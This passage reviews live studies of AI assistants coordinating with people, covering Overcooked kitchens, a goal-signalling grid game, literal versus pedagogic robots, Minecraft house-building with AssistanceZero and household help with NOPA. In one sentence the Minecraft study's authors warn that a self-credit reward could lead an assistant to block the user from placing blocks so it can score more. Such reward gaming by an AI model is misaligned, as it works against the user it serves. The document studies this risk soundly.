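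In the harder kitchen, the clone-trained agent outscored every standard population-trained agent, the reverse of what Strouse and colleagues had found. The best of the population-trained agents, the maximum-entropy one, scored 64. Liang and colleagues trained a generative model on that agent's partners, and an agent that practised with the generated partners instead scored 88.

Combining simulated and human data worked best. Liang and colleagues trained a generative model on simulated players, adjusted it with human recordings and then drew partners from it whose styles were close to real people's. The resulting agent scored 60% higher than the best standard agent in Counter Circuit and 43% higher in Multi-strategy Counter. A generative model trained only on human recordings improved on the single clone in only one of the two kitchens, probably because it had too few recordings.

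Ratings mostly followed the scores. In Multi-strategy Counter, however, people rated the agent trained with a generative model of human play above the clone-trained agent, although it scored no higher. The agent based on incompatible ways of playing received high ratings in Counter Circuit but did badly in Multi-strategy Counter. It had trained only with simulated partners that had not learned to use tomatoes.

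Yu and colleagues describe a similar problem in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023). In one of their kitchens, onion soup takes fewer moves than tomato soup, so every partner trained to earn points makes onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may want to use tomatoes, and a Fictitious Co-Play agent then spoils their plan. Yu and colleagues therefore include training partners with other preferences, even ones that lower the score.

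A population of partners that all pursue the same reward can vary in skill and habit and still fail to reflect what a particular person wants. Recordings of human play can show which differences matter, but a single clone trained on a few games captures only some of them. The live results support using both a varied population and human recordings.

### Training across many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues had also suggested making self-play work by training the agent in many different kitchens. It could not then rely on a routine that suited only one of them, so it might learn more general ways of cooperating. Six years later, in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) trained an agent through self-play alone in a vast number of randomly generated kitchens, without human data.

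Eighty people recruited through Prolific tested the agent, 40 in the Counter Circuit kitchen and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent had never encountered either kitchen, while the main agents it was compared with had trained in them. It still scored higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did (p < 0.001).

E3T scored highest. This self-play method makes the partner's actions partly random during training and learns to predict what the partner will do. But people rated the agents trained across many kitchens more highly. A version with extra practice in the test kitchen was rated significantly higher than E3T (p < 0.01). The version without that practice collided with people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that this version lost points by adapting to people with poor strategies and by moving out of their way.

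E3T is also the closest of these agents to one that assumes a noisy-rational user. It trains with a competent partner that makes random errors, each independent of the last. Unlike a noisy-rational user's errors, these do not become rarer as they become more serious. E3T's high score suggests that preparing for random mistakes can help an agent work with real people, even though their mistakes are often not random. But Jha and colleagues did not test how much of the score came from the random errors and how much from learning to predict the partner.

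Varying both the kitchens and the partners does not always work better. When Jha and colleagues trained E3T across many kitchens, it scored 28 with other agents in the five original kitchens, compared with 131 for their own method. Zhang, Liang and colleagues had more success by splitting training into two stages in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026). They first trained several self-play agents across many kitchens and saved versions at different skill levels. A new agent then practised with these partners across many kitchens and learned to predict what the kitchen would look like one step later, which requires some idea of what the partner is about to do.

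Seventy-three people from Prolific each played one game with each of six agents, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent scored significantly higher than the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play, the maximum-entropy agent and Jha and colleagues' agent. People also rated it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

It succeeded without having the most varied partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the partners in each population differed in the actions they chose in the same situation, with zero meaning no difference. Their own partners averaged 0.30 across the five kitchens, compared with 0.43 for the population built from incompatible ways of playing.

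*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) creates varied, suboptimal partners by making them act as if parts of the game were blocked. It reports that the resulting agent coordinated well with people in a live study of 40 participants. Human-agent pairs still generally scored lower than pairs of agents, which the paper attributes to differences in people's experience of the game.

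| Live study | People | Agent trained on human data? | Highest score | Best ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 60 | Yes | Clone-trained agent | Not reported |
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | Yes | Fictitious Co-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Yes | Generated partners, from simulated and human data | Mostly followed scores |
| Jha and colleagues | 80 | No | E3T | Self-play across many kitchens |
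| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | No | Varied partners and kitchens | Varied partners and kitchens |

Jha et al. and Zhang et al. show that an agent can work well with people without any human data. Neither study included an agent trained on human data, so they do not show whether such data would have improved the results.

### No comparison with playing alone

None of the five studies in the table compared people's scores when playing with an agent to their scores when playing alone. Participants in Strouse and colleagues' study played a practice game alone, but only as a tutorial. Carroll and colleagues had a rough estimate of how many soups one person could make alone (about 11 in 1,200 steps in Cramped Room), but used it only to decide which recordings to discard. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) likewise had its 30 participants play with three different agents, some in teams of two people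 and one agent.

Carroll and colleagues compared their agents with human partners. In Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages, people earned more with the clone-trained agent than pairs of people earned together.

Whether people would have done better alone depends on the kitchen. In Forced Coordination, a person alone cannot deliver any soup, so every soup delivered with an agent is an improvement. In Coordination Ring, one person can do the whole job, so an agent that keeps blocking the way could leave them with fewer soups than they would have delivered alone. These studies could not detect whether this happened to people who played with the self-play agents.

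## Live experiments with people who guess their partner's intention

In the usual user model, a person acts as if the assistant were not there. A cloned player may react to where its partner is standing, but it does not work out where the partner is going. People often do work this out, so someone who sees a colleague walking to the printer will not get up to fetch the same printout.

If users respond this way, an assistant's moves both advance the task and affect what users do next. Users may also choose their own moves to show the assistant what they want.

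### Level-0 and level-1 users

Yu, Kasumba and colleagues (2024), in *On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention*, designed an agent for people who infer its intention from its moves. In their opening example, a person and an AI agent need a hydrant and a fire extinguisher to put out a fire, and each can fetch one. The hydrant is closer to the person. An agent that assumes the person will take the nearest tool whatever the agent does goes for the extinguisher, and the slower player needs 12 steps. If the person is watching, the agent can head for the hydrant. The person sees this and fetches the extinguisher, and the slower player needs 9 steps.

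The user model comes from level-k reasoning, a framework in economics that sorts players by how deeply they reason about one another. A level-0 player ignores others' plans, while a level-1 player infers them by assuming that everyone else is level-0. In the classical version, level-0 players pursue their own goals optimally. Yu and colleagues replaced them with a behaviour-cloning model of real players, so their level-1 player expects others to make human mistakes.

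The level-1 person's belief that the agent has goal g is

B(g | moves so far) ∝ λ(g) × π(a₁ | s₁, g) × … × π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here λ(g) is the probability the person gives to the goal before seeing any moves, and π is the probability that a level-0 player with that goal would make each move. The full formula also includes the probability of each new state given the previous state and move, but this is the same for every goal and cancels out. The formula applies Bayes' rule as in goal inference, except that the person is now inferring the assistant's goal.

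Suppose an agent is heading for either a star or a triangle, and a person thinks the two are equally likely. The person thinks a typical player would move up 60% of the time when heading for the star and 30% when heading for the triangle. After one upward move, the person's belief in the star rises to 0.67, and after two, to 0.80. If no shortest path to the triangle went up, a person who expected only shortest paths would be certain of the star after one move.

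Yu and colleagues trained their belief-aware agent by trial and error with a simulated level-1 person, who guesses the agent's goal with this formula and acts on the guess. The agent therefore gets more reward in training when its early moves lead the simulated person to guess correctly.

### Recording how people play

The main game takes place on an 8 by 8 grid. The person can reach a star or a triangle, and the agent has a star and a triangle of its own. The team earns points if both players reach the same shape within 20 moves, and nothing if they reach different shapes or collide. The players move at the same time and cannot communicate.

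In Experiment 1, 190 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk played 30 games each. Yu and colleagues told each worker which shape to reach, and the agent headed for the matching one. The worker and the agent reached matching shapes in only 55.0% of games. They reached different shapes in 25.6% and collided in 15.8%.

Yu and colleagues trained a cloned model on the actions of 152 of these workers. It correctly predicted 79% of the actions of 19 others, compared with 45% for a model that always takes the shortest path. Some of this difference may arise because an open grid often has several equally short routes, and a model that predicts only one of them is wrong whenever a person takes another.

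The shortest-path model did better in a second experiment, where 200 workers navigated a smaller grid alone. It predicted 71% of their actions, and a cloned model predicted 84%. People may stray further from the shortest path when another player is around, although the grids also differed in size and layout.

These tests did not include a noisy-rational model, but its accuracy would probably have been similar to that of the shortest-path model. A noisy-rational model also assigns the highest probability to the best action, whatever the value of beta, so distinguishing the two would require a measure such as cross-entropy.

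### How well people guess an agent's goal

A belief-aware agent is useful only if its partner draws conclusions from its moves. In Experiment 2, 300 workers watched recorded sequences of four to eight moves and guessed which goal each player was heading for. Each worker saw moves from one of four kinds of agent and received three cents for each correct guess.

When the agent took the shortest path or moved like the cloned model, people guessed correctly only 55% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Yu and colleagues had trained the other two agents to make their goals easy to read by rewarding moves that would lead a simulated observer to the right goal. People guessed significantly better with these agents, and did best, at over 70%, when the simulated observer expected human-like moves instead of shortest paths.

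Yu and colleagues also tested how well their formula describes people's guesses. In the smaller grid, 200 workers each judged 25 sequences and were right 59% of the time. The level-1 model based on human-like moves matched 58% of their guesses, compared with 50% for the classical version.

However, the model's probabilities were too extreme. Its cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, was 0.75, which is better than the classical version's 0.93 but worse than the 0.69 a model would score by always giving both goals a probability of one half. It agreed with more than half of the guesses, but it gave its wrong predictions such high probabilities that they worsened its score more than its correct predictions improved it. The formula is therefore a weak description of what individual people believe.

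### The belief-aware agent with live partners

In Experiment 3, Yu and colleagues tested five agents in the main game without telling people which shape to reach. The self-play agent had trained with itself, the behaviour-only agent with the level-0 clone, and the belief-aware agent with the level-1 person. Fictitious Co-Play and the maximum-entropy agent had each trained with a population of eight simulated partners.

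They first ran 10,000 games with simulated people. The table shows the average reward for three of the agents.

| Simulated person | Self-play agent | Behaviour-only agent | Belief-aware agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Level-0 clone | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Level-1 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The belief-aware agent gained the most when the person read its moves, but it did worse than the behaviour-only agent when the person ignored them. By these scores, it would outperform the behaviour-only agent overall only if more than about 35% of players were level-1.

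Yu and colleagues then recruited 400 workers and assigned each to one agent. After three practice games, each worker played 30 games and received five cents for every game in which both players reached the same shape. Teams with the belief-aware agent earned more than teams with the behaviour-only agent (p < 0.0001), which earned more than teams with the self-play agent (p < 0.0001). Earnings did not differ significantly between teams with the behaviour-only agent and teams with Fictitious Co-Play (p > 0.1).

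The appendix describes a similar experiment with 300 workers, three agents and a simpler game. The person and the agent moved in separate grids, so they could not collide, but they still had to reach the same shape. The belief-aware agent again did better than the behaviour-only agent (p < 0.0001). The difference between the behaviour-only and self-play agents was also significant (p = 0.0166).

This second result is more striking because the belief-aware agent did much worse with the level-0 clone in simulation, scoring 0.46 compared with 0.76 for the behaviour-only agent. Its advantage with the simulated level-1 person was only 0.05, so about 85% of players would have to be level-1 for it to score higher on average. Real people do not divide neatly into these two types, but the agent's success with them is good evidence that many responded to its moves.

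The size of the advantage is less clear. Yu and colleagues report p-values but show the live averages only as bars in charts. The axes run from 0.5 to 0.9 in the main game and from 0.3 to 0.7 in the simpler one, so the differences look larger than they would if the axes started at zero. The paper also does not name its statistical test. Games by the same person are likely to have similar results, and if the test treated them as independent, the p-values are too small.

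### Why it helped people who guess badly

The agent designed for people who read its moves did well even though people are poor at reading moves. This is partly because the low scores in Experiment 2 were for agents that did not choose their moves to reveal their goals. An agent that learns to show its goal clearly is easier to guess correctly.

In one layout described by Yu and colleagues, the belief-aware agent started by moving up, toward its star, and 10 of 12 people also went to the star. The self-play agent moved down, which did not clearly show its goal, and only 5 of 13 people ended up at the matching shape. In another layout, most of the agents stayed still until the person had shown a preference, and the belief-aware and self-play agents did about equally well. Yu and colleagues chose these layouts as illustrations, so the examples show how a clear move can help but not how often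 it did.

People playing with an agent also have more evidence of its intention than people watching a short recording. Players can wait for another move or change direction after a wrong guess, and the agent can adapt to them.

Alternatively, people may mainly have needed a partner who committed to a goal early. If so, an agent that picked a shape at random and immediately headed for it by the clearest route might have worked almost as well, without any model of beliefs. Experiment 3 did not include such an agent. The model of beliefs may matter most for choosing which moves are clear, since people had trouble guessing the goals of the agents in Experiment 2 that took the shortest path.

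None of the five agents assumed a noisy-rational partner, so the results do not show how much a belief-aware agent gains over one that does. The self-play agent was the closest to a perfectly rational user model. The experiment also had no unassisted condition. A person alone could not have scored, because both players had to reach a shape, but pairs of people could have shown how well the game goes without an AI partner.

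The star and the triangle were also worth the same, so people lost nothing by following the agent's lead. If only the user knew which goal was worth reaching, an assistant that signalled its guess early and clearly might persuade an unsure user to pursue the wrong one.

### Should an assistant assume that people are teaching it?

A user who knows that an assistant is watching may choose actions that make their goal obvious. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined whether a robot should assume that people do this. They call a person literal if they pursue the goal with noisy-rational errors, and pedagogic if they also try to show the robot what the goal is. They call a robot literal or pedagogic according to which kind of person it assumes it is working with.

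In one example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement but not whether they may walk on the grass. It watches one person take the pavement. If the grass is off-limits, everyone takes the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a literal person is equally likely to take either, while a pedagogic person always takes the grass to show that it is allowed.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the grass is off-limits. After seeing the person on the pavement, a literal robot raises this to 0.67 and a pedagogic robot to 1. The pedagogic robot is right if the person was teaching, but if a literal person just happened to take the pavement, the robot may have wrongly ruled out that the grass is allowed.

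Milli and Dragan proved that the mismatch between a pedagogic robot and a literal person is never better than the opposite mismatch. In any game where both players receive the same payoff, the payoffs rank as follows:

pedagogic person, pedagogic robot ≥ pedagogic person, literal robot ≥ literal person, literal robot ≥ literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof starts with a pedagogic person and a pedagogic robot and changes one player at a time. Replacing the robot with a literal one cannot raise the payoff, because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person. Then replacing the person with a literal one cannot raise it either, because the pedagogic person has adapted to the literal robot and does at least as well with it as a literal person would. Finally, replacing the literal robot with a pedagogic one cannot raise the payoff, because the literal robot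 is by definition the best partner for a literal person.

If people really are pedagogic, the pedagogic robot is at least as good as the literal robot, so the proof does not favour the literal one. Which robot is better in practice depends on how people behave.

### Demonstrations from people who were trying to teach

Milli and Dragan tested this with recordings from an earlier experiment by Mark Ho and colleagues. Sixty people from Mechanical Turk had moved through grids containing a goal worth 10 points and tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or took away two points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. The participants knew the rules and received two cents per point. Some earned only their own points. Others also earned the points of a learner who would watch their moves and then play in a different grid, so they had a reason to teach.

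Milli and Dragan's robots watched the recordings and picked the most probable of the eight sets of rules. For each step, the pedagogic robot assumed that the person was maximising

reward + kappa × (increase in the probability a literal robot gives to the true rules)

again with noisy-rational errors. Kappa sets how much the person cares about teaching. Milli and Dragan used the values that Ho and colleagues had found to match people's demonstrations best.

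As the proof suggested, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate with people who were not teaching than the literal robot was with people who were. More surprisingly, even with people who were trying to teach, the pedagogic robot was slightly less accurate than the literal robot, though not significantly so. The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot when simulated people followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the problem was that real teachers differed from the model.

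Not everyone who was asked to teach behaved like the model of a teacher. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people in the ordinary condition, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% in the teaching condition. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

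This explains only part of the result, because even at 90%, the pedagogic robot would still have done better than the literal one. A model that mixed literal and pedagogic actions predicted people's moves much better, but giving it to the robot did not improve the robot's guesses. Real teachers must also have differed from the pedagogic model in ways that the mixture did not capture.

### Better predictions can give worse inferences

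Milli and Dragan show with a small example why a more predictive model may not help. Users have goal A or B and can take action x, y or z. Two users with goal A take x and one takes y. Two users with goal B take y and four take z.

| Model | Goal A: x, y, z | Goal B: x, y, z | Probability of A after y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Model 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | 1/3 |

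Model 1 matches the users' actions exactly, so it predicts them better than Model 2. Both models identify the goal with certainty after x or z, so their inferences differ only for the three users who took y. Model 1 gives each of these users' true goals a probability of 1/2, for a product of 0.125. Model 2 gives the true goal a probability of 1/3 for the one user with goal A and 2/3 for each of the two with goal B. The product is 0.148, so Model 2 infers goals better even though it predicts actions less accurately.

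Model 2 does better here because both models start with equal probabilities for the two goals, although six of the nine users had goal B, and model 2's error happens to offset this. With the correct starting probabilities, model 1 would score 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. The example shows that a test on recorded actions can favour a model that is worse for goal inference, and that wrong starting probabilities can change which model scores better.

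### The inference ceiling

Lazarski and Fisac defend the pedagogic robot, which they call pragmatic. They argue mainly that a literal robot can be impossible to correct, no matter how rational it assumes the user is.

Suppose the user takes an action that is optimal for both their true goal and a rival goal. Let b be the robot's starting probability for the true goal and b' its starting probability for the rival. The true goal has k optimal actions, and the rival has m.

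As beta grows without limit, a noisy-rational user chooses evenly among the optimal actions. The observed action then has a probability of 1/k under the true goal and 1/m under the rival. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of the true goal is

(b/k) / (b/k + b'/m) = m b / (m b + k b')

This is the inference ceiling. It is below one whenever the rival goal had a nonzero starting probability. If both goals have the same number of optimal actions, this action doesn't help the robot tell which goal is right. The literal robot in the grass example reached this limit, which is 0.67 when k = 1, m = 2 and the starting probabilities are equal.

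The formula also gives the limit of 2b / (1 + b) in the block-building task. The task starts with two stacked blocks. The person adds one, then the robot adds one. The person wants the first shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, so k = 1. The second shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order, so m = 2. With only two goals, b' is 1 − b.

The limit is above one half only if 4b is greater than 1 + b, which gives the threshold of one third. At b = 0.2, for example, the robot's probability for the first shape rises only to 0.33 after the person places a block at the side, so the robot places the last block on top and completes the second shape. If the person places a block on top instead, the robot becomes certain of the second shape and places the last block at the side, so the person doesn't get the shape they want either way.

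A pedagogic robot assumes that the person has thought about how a literal robot would respond. Each correct block is worth 1 and each wrong block -1. Suppose b is 0.2 and the literal robot chooses its actions with a beta of 1, so it sometimes makes mistakes. It would follow a side block with another side block with probability 0.34, and a top block with another top block with probability 0.12.

| What the person wants | Expected value of a side block | Expected value of a top block |
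|---|---|---|
| First shape | 0.68 | -0.24 |
| Second shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the second shape now has a reason to prefer the top block, because it leaves the literal robot less uncertain. The pedagogic robot can therefore treat a side block as a signal for the first shape. As the person's beta goes to infinity, the pedagogic robot's probability for the first shape approaches one, however low it started.

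Ordinary human error weakens the signal. If the person's beta is 5, the pedagogic robot raises its probability for the first shape from 0.2 to 0.71 and builds the right shape. At a beta of 2, the probability reaches only 0.42 and the robot still builds the wrong shape. The signal also weakens if the person expects the literal robot to make fewer mistakes. With a beta of 5 for that robot, the advantage of a top block for someone who wants the second shape falls from 0.44 to 0.07.

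Lazarski and Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible pair of strategies when every goal has its own signal and signalling sacrifices no value. The block task meets these conditions because a person who wants the second shape loses nothing by choosing the top. The office-supply example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues does not, because the person in it gave up some immediate value to be informative.

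### Accuracy against control

In reply to Milli and Dragan, Lazarski and Fisac argue that a pedagogic robot gives users more control even if its model of them is wrong. A user who wants the first shape can get it from a pedagogic robot by placing a block at the side, but cannot get it from a literal robot that starts below one third.

This control disadvantages users who are not signalling. A literal person who wants the second shape places a block at the side half the time, and a pedagogic robot interprets this as a request for the first shape. The table shows the effect in the simplest case, where the robot's starting probabilities match what users want, pedagogic users signal perfectly and literal users never make a bad move.

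| Share of users who want the first shape | Wrong shapes with a literal robot | Wrong shapes with a pedagogic robot if all users are literal | Share of pedagogic users above which the pedagogic robot does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | 78% |
| 20% | 20% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | 30% | 35% | 14% |

When the unexpected goal is rare, the literal robot makes fewer mistakes unless most people signal. But it makes all of its mistakes with users who have that goal, and they have no way to correct it.

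It is unclear from the human evidence how many people would signal. Lazarski and Fisac report only calculations, with no live participants. Milli and Dragan used recordings of people who had an incentive to teach another person, and no one worked with either robot. The pedagogic model fitted 70% of these people better, but the share who would signal to an assistant without being asked may be lower. Yu and colleagues' participants found it hard to infer another player's goal, and signalling is at least as demanding because people must predict how the robot will interpret their moves.

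Practice might help, because a user who wants the second shape and sees a pedagogic robot build the first can try placing a block on top next time, which will work. To measure how quickly people learn this, researchers would need to have them build several shapes in a row with each robot.

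## Live experiments on helping with a goal only the user knows

In the most ambitious live test of whether an agent can help with a goal that only the user knows, people built houses in the video game Minecraft with an assistant that couldn't see the plans. Neither the cooking game nor Yu and colleagues' game tested this.

### Building from a hidden plan

Laidlaw and colleagues built a simplified version of Minecraft in which two players share a space of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks. At each step, a player can move, wait, place a block or break one. The user sees the finished house as a transparent blueprint over the game, while the assistant sees only the current blocks and the user's actions. The team gains a point for each block correctly placed or broken and loses one for each mistake.

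The assistant can't score every goal in turn, because there are about 10^400 possible houses. Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. The assistant can still be useful early on, because some jobs require little knowledge of the plan. For example, once the user has outlined a foundation, the assistant can dig it out. Adding the final decorations requires knowing the plan in much more detail.

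Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, and it built none of the house. Most of its early blocks were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. Several changes, including rewarding it only for its own blocks, raised its share of the house to 7%. The researchers warn that this reward could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more by stopping the user from placing blocks so that it could place them itself.

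Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network reads the history of the game and produces four estimates:

- how promising each of the assistant's actions is
- how many points the team will earn from here
- which block belongs at each location in the finished house
- what the user will do next

The assistant then searches ahead by simulating one of its own actions and a likely response from the user. It works out the new situation and estimates the points by averaging over the houses it considers possible. It repeats this many times and favours the actions that the search chose most often. Suppose a location is either stone or empty in the finished house. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7, placing stone there earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average. At a probability of 0.4, it loses 0.2 points on average, so the assistant does better to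 wait for more evidence.

With a simulated user trained to imitate recordings of people, this assistant built 27% of the house. The simulated user placed and broke 158 blocks instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

### Eight models of a builder

An assistant trained this way needs a simulated user to practise with, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight simulated users. Two of them seek reward and use no human data. One is trained with PPO and a small bonus for acting randomly, and it approximates a noisy-rational user. The other plans ahead with AlphaZero, a method developed for games such as chess.

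The other six use recordings of five people building 18 houses, half alone and half with an experienced player as a helper. Three are behaviour-cloning models, and three combine a cloned model with planning. Each type has one version based on the solo recordings, one on the recordings with a helper, and one on both.

| Model of the user | Cross-entropy, people alone | Cross-entropy, people with a helper | House finished after 3 min | After 10 min | After 20 min |
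|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy-rational (PPO) | 12.23 | 12.24 | 79% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking planner (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 6.52 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Cloned, solo recordings | 2.11 | 2.15 | 8% | 30% | 58% |
| Cloned, recordings with a helper | 2.13 | 2.06 | 10% | 40% | 71% |
| Cloned, both | 1.89 | 1.99 | 9% | 41% | 71% |
| Cloned plus planning, solo recordings | 2.18 | 2.37 | 25% | 66% | 82% |
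| Cloned plus planning, recordings with a helper | 2.25 | 2.29 | 26% | 74% | 92% |
| Cloned plus planning, both | 1.98 | 2.20 | 26% | 75% | 91% |
| People | – | – | 25% | 80% | 95% |

The noisy-rational model was very bad at prediction. The game has over 20,000 actions, and a model that gave them all equal probability would score about 10 with natural logarithms, where lower is better. Most of those actions are unavailable at any given moment, so guessing among the available ones would score better. A model does worse than guessing only if it confidently predicts the wrong actions.

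This suggests that its beta was too high. The bonus for randomness had a weight of only 0.03, the one setting for which Laidlaw and colleagues report results. A value fitted to the recordings would have predicted people better and probably slowed the model down. The noisy-rational rule could therefore do better than its score of 12.23.

A fitted beta would probably still have left a large gap. Many blocks are equally good choices for the next move, and the rule gives them all the same probability. With 50 such blocks, the score is at least 3.9. People are more predictable than that because their next move depends on their last few. When Laidlaw and colleagues removed the user's previous action from the cloned model's input, its score worsened from 1.89 to 2.40. Removing the model's memory of the game instead worsened the score to 2.13.

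### Why good predictors built slowly

After three minutes, the best cloned model had finished 9% of a house, while people had finished 25%. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gap to compounding errors. In a prediction test, each step starts from a situation that a real person reached, so one bad prediction doesn't affect the next. When the model builds on its own, it has to continue from its own mistakes. A misplaced block creates a situation that appears in none of the 18 recordings, which makes another mistake more likely.

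A score of 1.89 means the model typically gave the person's real action a probability of about 0.15. That is a good prediction among so many options, but it leaves most of the probability on other actions. Many of these are harmless, but others waste a move or put a block in the wrong place.

The mixed models correct this by searching ahead for actions that earn points, while staying close to the actions the cloned model gives high probability. One setting controls how closely they follow the clone. At the weakest setting, the model finished 39% of a house in three minutes, and its cross-entropy in predicting people building alone was 2.28 (lower is better). At the strongest, it finished 21% and scored 1.91. Laidlaw and colleagues chose a setting in between, at which the model finished 26% and scored 1.98. This model predicted people almost as well as the best clone did, and built at about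 the same speed as people.

Like the noisy-rational model, the mixed model assumes that people lean toward actions that earn reward, but it starts from recorded habits instead of treating equally good actions alike. Its planning also assumes that the assistant will do nothing, so it doesn't represent a user who waits for the assistant to finish a wall.

### Training with one builder and testing with another

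Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight user models and tested every assistant with all eight. They used the same training method each time, so differences between the assistants come from the user model. The table gives medians over the eight simulated users for five of the nine conditions.

| Assistant's user model | Blocks the user placed or broke | House completed |
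|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 241 | 87% |
| Noisy-rational (PPO) | 227 | 89% |
| Reward-seeking planner (AlphaZero) | 212 | 84% |
| Cloned, both sets of recordings | 201 | 88% |
| Cloned plus planning, both sets | 182 | 88% |

The noisy-rational assistant still helped a little, saving the typical simulated user 6% of the work, compared with 24% for the assistant trained with the mixed model. The mixed model itself, the simulated user that most resembles people, needed 250 actions alone, 230 with the noisy-rational assistant and 183 with the assistant trained for it.

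This comparison favours the assistants that learned from human data, because six of the eight test users came from the same 18 recordings. An assistant trained with one of them has already trained with a user very similar to the others. The results also varied between users. The noisy-rational assistant made slightly more work for the model cloned from solo recordings, which needed 184 actions with the assistant and 175 alone, although together they completed 61% of the house instead of 59%.

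The noisy-rational builder needed 389 actions alone and between 401 and 537 with help, depending on which of the eight assistants it had. Perhaps it builds so fast that an assistant has little time to learn the plan before making mistakes that need correcting. If so, assistants may help very skilled users less than slow users.

### Sixteen people and four ways to build

For the live study, Laidlaw and colleagues recruited 16 people and gave each a different house to build. Each participant built it alone for practice, then four more times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an expert human player. The order of these four builds varied between participants because people get faster at a house they have built before. Participants did not know which assistant they had or whether the assistants differed.

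Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant by imitation, a common way of training AI systems. They had a cloned builder produce 10,000 recordings, hid the blueprints and trained a network to predict the builder's actions. They then trained the network further to copy the human helper in their recordings. In simulation, the resulting assistant built about 3% of the house.

Participants rated how helpful each assistant was on a scale from 1 to 5:

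| Assistant | Average rating | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation-trained | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Expert human | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

Participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone (p < 0.05). Because the same people built the same houses with and without help, this is direct evidence that the assistant saved them work. The count includes blocks that participants broke to fix the assistant's mistakes, so it already includes some of the extra work those mistakes caused.

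Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one example, it built the walls one block too high. When the user broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the right height and broke the rest.

The test was a one-sided test for a reduction, and a two-sided test would have required a larger effect to reach the same threshold. The count also leaves out walking, waiting and watching the assistant, so it doesn't show that people finished sooner or found the work easier.

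The study compares training methods more than user models. It tested only the assistant trained with the mixed model with real people, so it has no live comparison with a noisy-rational version. The simulated results suggest that such a version would have saved people less work, but can't show how real users would have adapted to it.

### Helping around the house

Other researchers have studied hidden goals in VirtualHome, a simulated home where characters set tables and put away food. In the Watch-And-Help challenge, a helper watched a recording of someone completing a task, then helped them reach the same goal. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems* (2025) notes that real people controlled the user's character, Alice, in some of its experiments.

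A helper that has seen a recording of the whole task has an easier job than most assistants. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) removed the recording in *NOPA*, so the helper had to work out the goal while the user was pursuing it. They note that earlier helpers, when unsure of the goal, sometimes undid things the user had already finished.

Their helper, also called NOPA, chooses among about 660 goals, such as setting the kitchen table for three. A neural network proposes 20 goals, based on how the home has changed since the start. For each goal, a planning program predicts the user's next 15 steps. If the user does something that isn't in a goal's plan, the helper discards that goal. When no goals are left, or after 15 steps, the network proposes 20 more.

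Discarding goals this way means one odd step by the user can eliminate the right goal, as it can in a model that assumes a perfectly rational user. NOPA has two safeguards against this. The same goal can appear several times with different plans, and the network can propose a discarded goal again later.

The helper then looks for a small job worth doing, such as moving a plate to the table. It scores each job as

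chance that the user needs it × steps saved − the helper's own steps − disorder caused

with a weight on each term. Suppose that fetching a plate would take the user 30 steps and the helper 10, that the first two weights are 1, and that the job causes no disorder. If the plate is needed with probability 0.9, the job scores 0.9 × 20 − 10 = 8. If the probability is 0.4, it scores −2, and the helper is better off waiting.

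In one example, the user walked to the dishwasher, and the helper ruled out goals that involved food kept elsewhere. When the user picked up a fork, the helper went for a plate. It didn't need to guess which table the user meant until the user walked toward one. In other cases, it handed an object to the user instead of guessing where it belonged, or put back a fork that turned out not to be needed.

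Puig and colleagues recruited 10 people for 40 trials across 10 tasks. In each trial, a participant worked alone, with NOPA, with a helper that acted only on the most probable goal, or with a helper that pursued a random goal. NOPA ranked first among the helpers, and their order was the same with people as with a simulated user. NOPA's speed-up with people did not differ significantly from that with the simulated user (p = 0.40).

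The solo trials allow a comparison of assisted and unassisted people, which most of the cooking studies lacked. However, 40 trials spread evenly over 10 tasks and four conditions leave only one trial per combination, so a difference in speed could reflect who happened to do the task. With so little data, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that people and the simulated user benefited equally.

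None of these helpers used a noisy-rational model or learned from human recordings. The network learned from thousands of tasks performed by the planning program, so the live result suggests that a goal predictor trained on efficient simulated behaviour can also work with people in simple household tasks. A successor, *MindZero* (2026), keeps the same planner but changes how the helper infers goals, and tests the helper in apartments that did not appear in training.

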